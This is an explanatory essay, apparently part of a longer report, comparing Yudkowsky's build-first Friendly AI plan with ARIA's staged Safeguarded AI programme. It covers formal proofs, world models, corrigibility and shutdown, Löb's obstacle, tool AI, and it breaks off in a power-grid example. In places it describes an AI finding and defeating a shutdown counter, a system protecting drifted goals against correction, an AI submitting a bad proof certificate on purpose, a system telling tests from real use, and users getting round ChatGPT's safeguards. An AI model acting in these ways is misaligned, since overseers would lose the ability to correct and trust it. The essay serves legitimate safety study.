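# Building one proven-safe AI first, or certifying AI domain by domain: two strategies for provable safety

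## What do the two strategies propose, and what counts as a proof of safety?

The aim of provable safety is to show by mathematical proof, not testing alone, that an AI system will stay within limits set by people. Engineers already prove properties of aircraft controllers and medical-device software this way. Over the past twenty-five years, researchers in two programmes have hoped to do the same for AI systems more capable than their makers. Both groups fear that such a system, if badly built, could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They differ on what to build, who should build it, in what order, and on whose authority.

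The older strategy, building one proven-safe AI first, goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who gave the name *Friendly AI* to a superintelligence designed to have, and to keep, goals that are good for humanity. A small team would work out the mathematics of such goals, prove that a single system would keep them, and launch it before anyone else built a superintelligence without that property. The team would decide when to launch, and the goals it had written would govern what happened afterwards. Because the system would be more capable than its rivals, it would protect the world from unsafe ones, so the plan leaves little role for regulators or treaties.

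The newer strategy is a staged plan that begins with AI for bounded jobs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) names electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks as possible first domains. For each job, experts working with AI would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, and people would audit the description. A *gatekeeper*, an AI-assisted safeguard, would then let the AI agent act only within verified limits. Many organisations would repeat this domain by domain. Regulators and public deliberation would settle how much risk is acceptable, and Dalrymple hopes the main players in AI would agree to use their most powerful systems only inside such safeguards. Because it starts with bounded jobs, the plan can begin with much smaller proofs than Friendly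 AI needs. But it needs far more cooperation, since an AI built outside the scheme stays dangerous while the scheme matures.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving, in a logic precise enough for a computer to check every step, that a design has a stated property. For example, suppose a lift's controller tracks whether the doors are open and whether the motor is on. It can start the motor only while the doors are closed and open the doors only while the motor is off, and it changes one thing at a time. The property to prove is that the lift never moves with its doors open, which for the controller means that the motor is never on while the doors are open.

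The proof runs by induction. The lift starts with its doors closed and its motor off, which is safe. A single step could lead from a safe state to the forbidden combination in only two ways. Either the motor starts while the doors are open, which the rule for the motor forbids, or the doors open while the motor is on, which the rule for the doors forbids. So every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, and no sequence of steps, however long, ends in the forbidden one. Ten thousand test rides would show an inspector only what happened on those rides, but the proof covers every ride the controller can produce, including those caused by patterns of button-pressing nobody has thought of.

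But in the proof, "doors closed" means only that a switch signals that they are closed. If the switch sticks, it can signal "closed" while the doors are open, so the motor starts and someone may fall into the shaft. Likewise, "motor off" stands in for "not moving", but a cabin with a worn brake can drift with its motor off. Both accidents can happen without any mistake in the proof, because the proof describes a lift with a perfect switch and a perfect brake.

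The specification can also be incomplete. "Never move with the doors open" doesn't cover doors closing on a child's hand, and a lift that never moves would satisfy it. A person has to notice these omissions, because a proof-checking program only checks the design against the specification it is given. A proof about the lift therefore protects passengers only to the extent that the model matches the real machine and the specification covers what passengers need.

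Attackers have already exploited this gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave the staged plan its technical vocabulary, cites formally verified systems that intruders broke by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. One remedy it discusses is to extend the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, with a protocol that reveals tampering. The proofs would still rely on assumptions about the physics of the components, but those are much better tested than the assumption that a chip works as intended.

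The same paper shows how to include doubt about a model in the guarantee. If a proof establishes safety for *n* steps, and there is reason to think the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the safety property should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that probability is about 99 per cent over ten thousand steps, but about 37 per cent over a million. No proof supplies ε, which has to come from measurement and judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, in which past measurements are a poor guide.

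The main reason to seek proof anyway is that testing depends on assumptions in the same way and covers less. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. Tests can expose faults, but they give much weaker grounds for saying that none remain, especially if the system can tell a test from real use.

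### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which their Definition 3.1 requires to be backed by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a pathogen.

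The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the DNA screener, it relates molecular structures to disease. Without a world model, one could prove facts about the system's outputs, such as that it never approves a particular sequence, but not about how those outputs affect people. The definition requires the model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also allow for more behaviours than the world will actually produce, so that a system that is safe under all of them is safe under the real ones.

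People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the AI's actions to be safe for each. The wider the set, the fewer useful actions pass the check, so a lift that had to be safe whatever its passengers did might never be allowed to move.

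The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of a defined harm. Under the definition, it should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties sit at level 3, and level 7 is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The staged plan can start near the middle of that scale, but Friendly AI belongs close to the top because its goals must serve humanity in every situation it will meet. An inaccurate specification also does more harm as AI improves, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises against that measure.

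The *verifier* establishes that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the best case it produces a *proof certificate*, which is evidence a small, trusted program can check, regardless of how the proof was found. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check one. This difference is very important to the staged plan because an untrusted AI can do the searching, and its makers need to trust only the checker. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that ARIA's programme published in May 2026, that people then place most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they have to understand and audit carefully. She adds that whoever receives a certificate needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

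Critics may object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which are at least written down in theirs. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument falls short because a dangerous AI might rely on a model that no human could read, whereas certification requires one that humans can audit. The argument about written assumptions is stronger because regulators and outsiders can challenge assumptions they can see, though those assumptions may still be false.

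### Absolute proof, upper bound, converging estimate

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength. An absolute proof shows that the harm cannot occur in the model. The lift proof is absolute because, within its model, the probability that the lift moves with its doors open is zero.

A sound upper bound is a number with a proof that the probability of harm in the model is no higher. Suppose engineers add a door switch to the model of the lift. The switch sticks on at most one journey in a million, and the lift can move with its doors open only when the switch sticks. The engineers can then prove that the chance of the lift moving with its doors open is at most one in a million per journey, though the true chance may be far lower. A regulator can compare the bound with a legal threshold, much as regulators do for other dangerous machinery.

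A converging estimate gets closer to the true probability as the computer does more work, and would reach it with unlimited computation, but it may be too low at any point before then. If the true chance of an accident is one in ten thousand per journey, a simulator that runs a thousand random journeys will produce no accidents about nine times in ten, and its estimate will then be zero. More computation would correct the error, but the estimate alone doesn't show how much more is needed.

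Even the plan's supporters do not fully agree on how much of this range should count. Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where even an unfinished search comes with a bound on how much it has left uncovered. In version 1.1 of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple also accepts level 7, where estimates have only a long-run guarantee, provided that their makers actively search for failures as well. More systems could meet this looser standard, but it also allows estimates that could be wrong when an operator relies on them.

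### Singleton, sovereign, pivotal act and acute risk period

A proof about one AI system does not establish what everyone else's systems will do. Both strategies aim to end the "acute risk period", which in arguments about AI usually means the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AI. LessWrong's wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly, as the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by building an AI that rapidly outgrows human power.

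A *pivotal act* is an action that changes the strategic situation so much that unsafe AI built by others no longer threatens everyone. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, applies the term strictly. An AI that prevented all hostile superintelligences from arising would qualify, but one that cured cancer would not. The entry also considers an AI that can only produce machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance, and concludes that nobody has an obvious way to save the world with one. This is a fair challenge to the staged plan, because its certificates change the world only through the systems that people deploy.

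*Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A sufficiently powerful friendly superintelligence would be a singleton, and a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one too.

A *sovereign* is an AI that acts in the world on its own judgement to pursue broad, long-range goals. Pablo's *Sovereign AI*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In its full form, the build-first plan is to build a sovereign that becomes a singleton. A pivotal act need not involve a sovereign or a singleton, since one of the candidates Arbital lists is a limited AI that carries out one decisive task for its operators.

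### Main dates, 2001 to 2026

- **2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2005:** Bostrom writes his note on the singleton, which appears in a journal the following year.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2023:** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turns to seeking an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
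- **February 2024:** Dalrymple publishes the first version of the ARIA thesis.
- **May 2024:** Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI.
- **28 November 2025:** Dalrymple explains, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), why the programme is dropping its machine-learning strand.
- **May 2026:** Ammann, by now the programme's director, publishes the revised thesis.
- **4 September 2026:** ARIA opens a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

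## What did the build-first plan require a small team to prove?

Yudkowsky worked out the build-first plan in public over more than a decade at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). No single text contains the whole plan. He described the machine in 2001, its goal in 2004 and the strategic case in 2006. In 2014, two MIRI researchers explained what mathematics was still missing.

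### The machine and what it would do after launch

The team would write a *seed AI*, a program able to understand and improve its own code, and successive versions would do most of the work of reaching superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought such a system might very quickly far surpass human ability. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since that safeguard would fail as the system improved, and concluded that safety had to come from the system's goals.

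Early in the system's development, its programmers would also limit how much it could improve itself without their approval. Yudkowsky proposed a counter for a program that normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day. At 50,000 improvements without a programmer's approval, the program would stop improving itself and alert its programmers. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. He called the counter a makeshift measure because a system clever enough to read all of its own code would find it, and would leave it alone only if its goals gave it a reason to.

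A mature Friendly AI would act as what Yudkowsky called a *Transition Guide*, with more influence over the world than any group of people could have. He expected it to turn itself into a *Sysop*, an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The Sysop would let people do as they liked with their own share of matter, but would refuse if they tried to make a weapon of it or to create a mind in order to abuse it. He argued that if every new superintelligence ruled its own territory instead, most might be benign, but sooner or later one would attack its neighbours, or torture the minds inside its borders behind defences that nobody could break.

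A Sysop would be a sovereign that had become a singleton, but Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build that outcome in. They would supply the goal, and the AI would work out from the facts whether one authority or many would serve that goal better. The team could therefore prove in advance only that the AI would act for the right reasons, not what it would do after launch.

### Why a small team seemed enough

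In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. A careful project would then lose little time to a careless one, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. He also thought that delay favoured careless projects, because faster computers let people find a working AI by blind search with less understanding, but don't help anyone understand Friendliness.

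Yudkowsky (2006) later added a political argument, in the draft of a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A worldwide ban fails if one group defects, and a law needs a majority, but a local effort needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. He dismissed plans that need everyone as unworkable, and preferred local effort where it could suffice. For AI, it could suffice only if the first Friendly superintelligence gained a decisive lead over later rivals, which depends on how fast AI improves.

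The estimate of effort was the weakest part of this case. Yudkowsky based it on his own theory, before anyone had built either part of the system. MIRI's researchers then spent many years on the mathematics of Friendliness without producing a design, while others built steadily more capable AI without it.

### Four things to prove

For the launch to be safe, four separate statements had to be true:

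- The goal is one that humanity would want a superintelligence to pursue.
- The finished system really has that goal, and not merely one that looked the same during development.
- The goal survives every change the system makes to itself.
- The reasoning by which the system approves its successors is sound.

A team that proved only the last three might preserve a disastrous goal for ever.

### Choosing the goal: extrapolated volition

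In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A follows his decision but ignores his *volition*, which is for box B.

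For humanity as a whole, the AI would model individual minds, work out how each person's wishes would develop, and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that weaken such an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person's future wishes might go either way. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is today. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the young AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

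Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point. It would mainly be used to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, which could then replace it. On the SL4 mailing list, he explained that extrapolated humanity might even choose to write some code other than a Friendly AI. The programmers could therefore make mistakes, as long as the initial procedure was good enough to find and correct them.

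Nobody proved that this is the right goal, and it is hard to say what theorem could prove it. A team could at most prove that a program computes some formal definition of volition, not that the definition captures what people want. Goertzel made much the same objection to "provably Friendly" designs in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, and added that the proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

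Yudkowsky conceded that the procedure might produce something terrible. He called it "a real possibility" that a selfish 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, partly because he expected to get some of the rights wrong and partly because he thought programmers should not decide such things for everyone else.

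Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a *Last Judge*, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the answer was no, they might try another goal, perhaps three in all, but if they searched through sixteen they would be picking the future they liked best. If the answer was yes, they would set the AI irrevocably in motion. But Yudkowsky also expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. A judge could therefore reject a good future or, having learned to discount horror, approve a bad one.

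### Giving the system that goal

Even if the team chooses the right goal, it still has to make the AI pursue that goal and not something that merely resembles it. Yudkowsky's standard example of this failure was an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. In the 2006 draft he called this a technical failure, as opposed to the philosophical failure of choosing the wrong goal. He illustrated it with an old story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognize the weather instead.

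In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's December 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein broke the task into research problems. In one of them, programmers want an AI to make diamond and define the goal in terms of carbon atoms. The AI later discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, so carbon atoms are no longer basic items in its description of the world. It then has to work out what the old goal refers to in the new description. A superintelligence would probably revise its physics more than once, and a goal about human volition is much harder to translate than one about carbon.

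The agenda also asked for systems that tolerate their makers' errors. In *Corrigibility* (2015), a supporting paper listed on MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* page, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button. It should neither prevent people from pressing it nor manipulate them into doing so, and it should build the same behaviour into any successor. They tried several ways of writing this into the agent's goals, but could not show that any of them met all the requirements. On whether a system has its intended goal, MIRI produced clear statements of problems but no proof about any realistic system.

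### Keeping the goal through a thousand rewrites

A system that judges every proposed change by its present goals should reject a change that would give it different ones, which is an informal reason to expect its goals to last. But the system can still make mistakes, and the small risks that come with an imperfect world model compound over many steps. For this reason, Yudkowsky looked in 2004 for self-improvement that was "deductive (probability ∼100%)".

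Suppose each rewrite preserves the goals with probability 0.999, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the probability of error per rewrite, ε, would have to be about 1 in 100,000, from (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99. For the same chance over a million rewrites, ε would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

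The build-first plan's strongest reason for demanding proof was that testing could hardly establish such rates. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 trials in a row without an error. Those trials would also have to resemble rewrites by later, more capable versions of the system, which do not exist yet.

If each rewrite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, the total risk over 1,000 rewrites is at most 1 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The figure of 37 per cent, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites with an error probability of 0.001 each, does assume independence. Suppose instead that the only source of error is a one in a thousand chance that the system's method of checking rewrites contains a flaw that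 spoils all of them. Each rewrite still has an error probability of 0.001, but the goals survive all 1,000 with probability 99.9 per cent. A real system would probably use much the same method each time, so its errors would tend to occur together. In that case, the soundness of the method should concern the team more than the number of rewrites.

The error rate might also fall as the system becomes more capable. If the first rewrite has a 0.1 per cent risk of error and each later rewrite has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 0.2 per cent however many rewrites there are.

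Correction can help as well. Suppose that after a bad rewrite, each later one has a 10 per cent chance of restoring the original goals. The long-run probability that the system has the right goals is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99 per cent, even after millions of rewrites. But a system whose goals have changed would judge later rewrites by the new goals, and so protect them. Someone outside the system would have to notice the change, keep a copy of the old system and have the power to restore it before the altered one did lasting damage. The programmers could do this while the AI was young, but they would give up that power at the irrevocable launch.

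Near-certainty at every step is therefore necessary only if errors are roughly independent, the error rate stays constant, and nobody can undo a mistake. The last condition comes from Yudkowsky's design rather than from any law of nature.

### Trusting a successor: the obstacle from Löb's theorem

A system that builds a smarter successor cannot check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it would already be as smart. It has to approve the successor's way of reasoning instead. MIRI called this problem *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors cannot predict what characters much smarter than themselves would do.

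In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified case. Their agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves in T is true. If φ means "this action serves the goal" and □φ means "T proves φ", then T must prove □φ → φ for every action the successor might choose. But Löb's theorem (1955) states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ itself. So the agent cannot approve its successor's reasoning in general; it can approve only conclusions that T already proves individually. It can approve a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor can approve only one with a theory weaker still, and this can continue for only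 a finite number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the obstacle for idealised agents, each with drawbacks. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims and learn to trust their own later probabilities, but only in the limit and with an impractical amount of computation.

These results concern agents that demand a formal proof before they trust anything, so they do not show that an AI's goals will drift. People often rely on better-informed colleagues without such a proof, and an AI could likewise accept a successor on strong evidence. But each rewrite would then carry some risk of error, and the calculation for 1,000 rewrites would apply again. The results also show that the plan was far from complete. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called keeping a goal fixed under self-modification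 "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Nine years later, he and Herreshoff had no satisfactory account of how an agent could trust a copy of its own reasoning.

One commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong post that introduced the 2014 paper, doubted that theory could come first. The commenter argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype helps people think about safety. A team following the build-first plan could use prototypes while they were weak, but it could not learn by trial and error from the launch itself.

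### Karnofsky's objection and the tool alternative

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He considered the case the institute hoped for, in which its team had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and believed the argument was airtight. He also supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at more than 90 per cent if the team then switched the AI on, because the whole argument would rest on theory that nobody had tested in the conditions that mattered.

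The 90 per cent figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and it seems high for an argument that has passed so much scrutiny. But the reason for it, that all hundred checkers may share a false premise, is sound. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, accepted part of this the following year in a post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

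Karnofsky's alternative was *tool AI*. Google Maps finds a route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A very powerful AI could work the same way. It would find the actions that score best on some measure and explain them to a person, who would decide what to do. If the measure was wrong, the person could ignore the advice. No one would need to prove that the tool had the right goals, and people could use it to study how to build safer agents.

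In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps is a misleading model for tool AI because its users already know what a good route is and can take in the whole answer at a glance. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy might have millions of consequences, and the tool would have to select which ones to report. Selecting well would require a way to predict which consequences people care about, which is much of the original problem. He also objected that tool AI was one proposal among many, not the obvious default.

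Yudkowsky was right that advice from a far more capable system can be dangerous if nobody can evaluate it. Developers have also shown how unstable an advice-only arrangement is by turning language models that answered questions into agents that carry out tasks. But when a tool proposes a flawed plan, people still have a chance to notice the flaw, which they lose if the system acts at once. The staged plan keeps part of Karnofsky's idea, since its proof certificates let people use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

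### From a sovereign to a limited system, and then to a halt

MIRI lowered its aim in stages. Its 2014 agenda already had a section on error tolerance, and Taylor et al. (2016) applied the same idea to machine learning, asking how to design systems that avoid large side effects even when their objectives are imperfect. In Arbital entries from the same period, Yudkowsky treated extrapolated volition as a goal for some later AI and held that the first one should carry out a limited task under its operators' direction.

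By December 2017 MIRI described its target as a *minimal aligned AGI*, meaning roughly the least capable general AI with which people could end the acute risk period. This left the team with much less to prove. It would need good reason to believe that the system would do one job, have no dangerous side effects and stop when told to, but it would no longer need a complete account of what humanity wants. The job had to be a pivotal act, though, so the system would still be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if the team was wrong, for example about whether it would stay limited to that job.

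MIRI kept much of its new research private from 2018, and at the end of 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, chief executive Malo Bourgon wrote that research on aligning AI was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its earlier plan had needed one team, but the new one needs almost every government, and Yudkowsky had called that kind of strategy unworkable in 2006. MIRI's leaders had concluded that the proofs would come too late, but not that they were impossible to find.

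### Who still wants to build first?

The closest successor is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024. Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026) that the company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Citing *The Economist*, Singh put its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (July 2026) reported that SSI was getting access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing hardware.

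SSI's original plan resembled Yudkowsky's in its order of work. The company had about 20 employees in early 2025 and intended to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The plan may have changed. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put the staff at more than 50 and quoted an investor, Gavin Baker, who expected a first language model within days. Singh's account in October mentions no released model. If SSI does sell a model before it builds superintelligence, its timetable will look more like that of other AI companies.

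SSI has no known equivalent of Friendly AI's proof obligations, and outsiders do not know how it would show that a superintelligence was safe. When JNS described the company's website, it offered little beyond a 223-word mission statement. Unnamed experts cited by Globes speculate that SSI's model may be able to update its own parameters while it reads. If so, SSI faces a form of Yudkowsky's old problem, because a system that keeps changing may lose properties it had when it was tested.

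Singh names the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people could analyse before deployment. This work is closer to a proof than anything SSI has announced, but it does not require a single decisive launch and would fit a staged plan equally well.

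## How is the staged plan meant to work, and what has become of it?

The staged plan partly descends from build-first thinking. Its earliest version was *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. That version still ended in one large deployment that would protect the world from unsafe AI. In 2024 his programme at ARIA replaced that deployment with a series of smaller ones, and it has since made computer security its first target.

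### The 2022 version: one verified deployment

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. He proposed splitting up jobs that a single trained agent would combine. Some AI systems would help scientists model the world and help people state what they want. Others would search for a plan, and a third group would carry it out. Before launch, a verified checker would establish limits on what the plan could do within the model.

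A coalition would then deploy one top-level *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, which would pass tasks to narrower systems. Dalrymple suggested it might run for some number of decades and expected it to begin by building "planetary-scale infrastructure". He saw it as a defence against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he feared somebody would build before researchers learned how to give an AI trustworthy values. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, called the policy's task a "pivotal process" and mentioned nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples. The plan resembled MIRI's later aim of a limited but decisive AI, because both depended on one powerful system being safe when its makers switched it on.

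The proof would have covered much less than Friendly AI's. Dalrymple looked for a property somewhere between "don't kill everyone" and everything humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse. Kolly and Segerie report that he compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels but no deep understanding of music. He hoped to define most harms as violations of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. A rule against such violations would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

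He also wanted a time limit. An agent whose reward turns negative after a deadline has a reason to stop by then, so its makers get a shutdown timer without having to solve MIRI's harder shutdown-button problem. Kolly and Segerie give one week as an example time limit for the top-level policy, far less than the decades in the original post. They warn that a partial list of harms might be risky to rely on for decades, even if it would protect people for a few weeks.

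Dalrymple proposed allowing for mistakes in the world model by using a set of models and judging each plan by the one in which it does worst. If scientists know only that a chemical has a 1 to 3 per cent chance of leaking from its container, for example, the checker would assume 3 per cent. This method, a form of *infra-Bayesian* reasoning, avoids assigning a probability to each model, but it gives no protection if none of the models is correct.

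The plan rested on four assumptions: that people could build and understand a sufficiently accurate world model, that a manageable list of harms would be enough, that checkers could handle systems this large, and that time limits would work. Dalrymple argued that if any of them failed, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the checker, which would fail to find a proof. It is much less certain for the model and the list of harms, since a dangerous plan can pass the check because the danger is missing from both.

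The model would also have been enormous. Kolly and Segerie describe a project that would review some 2 million scientific papers with the help of AI systems close to AGI. Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer of their post found that very implausible, and doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run even a provably safe robot factory. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best verification methods went from handling networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022. But for agents that learn by trial and error, verification still worked only in simple environments.

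Kolly and Segerie's main technical worry was that an AI able to help build such a model might already be able to improve itself. The plan therefore needed strong global coordination before it could finish. In their roadmap, drawn up with Dalrymple, the leading AI companies would commit themselves by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be at work by 2029. The 2022 plan combined the hardest requirement of each strategy: a single launch that had to go right and a prior agreement among rivals.

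It also lacked a working example. Kolly and Segerie had suggested applying the method to a toy version of the video game Super Mario and then to smart electricity grids. About two years later, in a review of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one of them regretted that nobody had produced the toy version and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

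### The 2024 version, step by step

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his post saying that his ARIA thesis had made it largely outdated. The thesis describes a procedure that organisations could repeat for one application after another, and it contains no top-level policy for the whole world.

The plan starts with the world model. As Dalrymple describes it, AI assistants extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and propose equations to fit them. Experts question and correct these proposals, much as programmers review each other's code. Human teams then audit the finished model, because every later proof relies on the assumption that it is true.

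Once the model is in place, people can use its terms to define harm. One specification in the thesis limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This limit doesn't cover accidents that the controller didn't cause, even ones it could have prevented, so a hospital or a railway would need further rules.

Next, developers train the controller. They turn a frontier model into a neural network that is easier to verify, for example by removing parts of the model or by training a smaller network to imitate it. This network controls the equipment instead of the frontier model. When the verifier finds a case in which the network would break the specification, the developers can add that case to the training data.

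An AI then searches for a proof certificate. One kind, a *barrier certificate*, is a formula that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be below zero in every permitted starting state and above zero in every harmful state, and the controller must never let it rise above zero. If a checker confirms all three conditions, the system can never reach a harmful state in the model. If the AI has proposed a bad formula, by mistake or on purpose, the check fails. For systems that involve chance, related formulas put an upper limit on the probability of harm, usually over a stated period.

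The last step deals with the possibility that the model is wrong. While the controller runs, a *runtime monitor* compares incoming measurements with what the model allows. If they disagree, or if the verifier cannot confirm that the controller's next action is safe, a *backup controller* takes over. The backup performs less well, but its guarantee holds in a wider range of situations. Monitoring also reduces the computation needed, because a fast verifier only has to check the situation that has arisen, while proving in advance that a controller is safe in every possible situation may take far too long.

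### A worked example: keeping a grid at 50 Hz

An electricity grid shows how these parts would fit together. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real network or an ARIA project.

Suppose that an AI controller decides which power stations run and when large batteries charge or discharge. The grid runs at 50 Hz, and the spinning rotors in its power stations store 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. A power station supplying 1 GW suddenly fails. Until something replaces that supply, the rotors make up the difference by slowing down. In the first second they lose 1 of their 200 gigawatt-seconds, or 0.5 per cent. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so the frequency falls by about half that percentage. At first it therefore falls by

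1 × 50 / (2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second.

If the frequency must stay above 49.5 Hz, the 0.5 Hz margin lasts about 4 seconds. A control room operator could hardly diagnose the fault and respond in that time, so the engineers need an automatic response they have checked beforehand.

**World model.** The model contains the equation above and a list of assumptions. The grid starts at 50 Hz, and the rotors store at least 200 gigawatt-seconds. Only one power station fails at a time, and the loss is at most 1 GW. After a failure, the batteries wait one second and then raise their output steadily, reaching full power two seconds later. The chance that they do not respond is at most one in a million.

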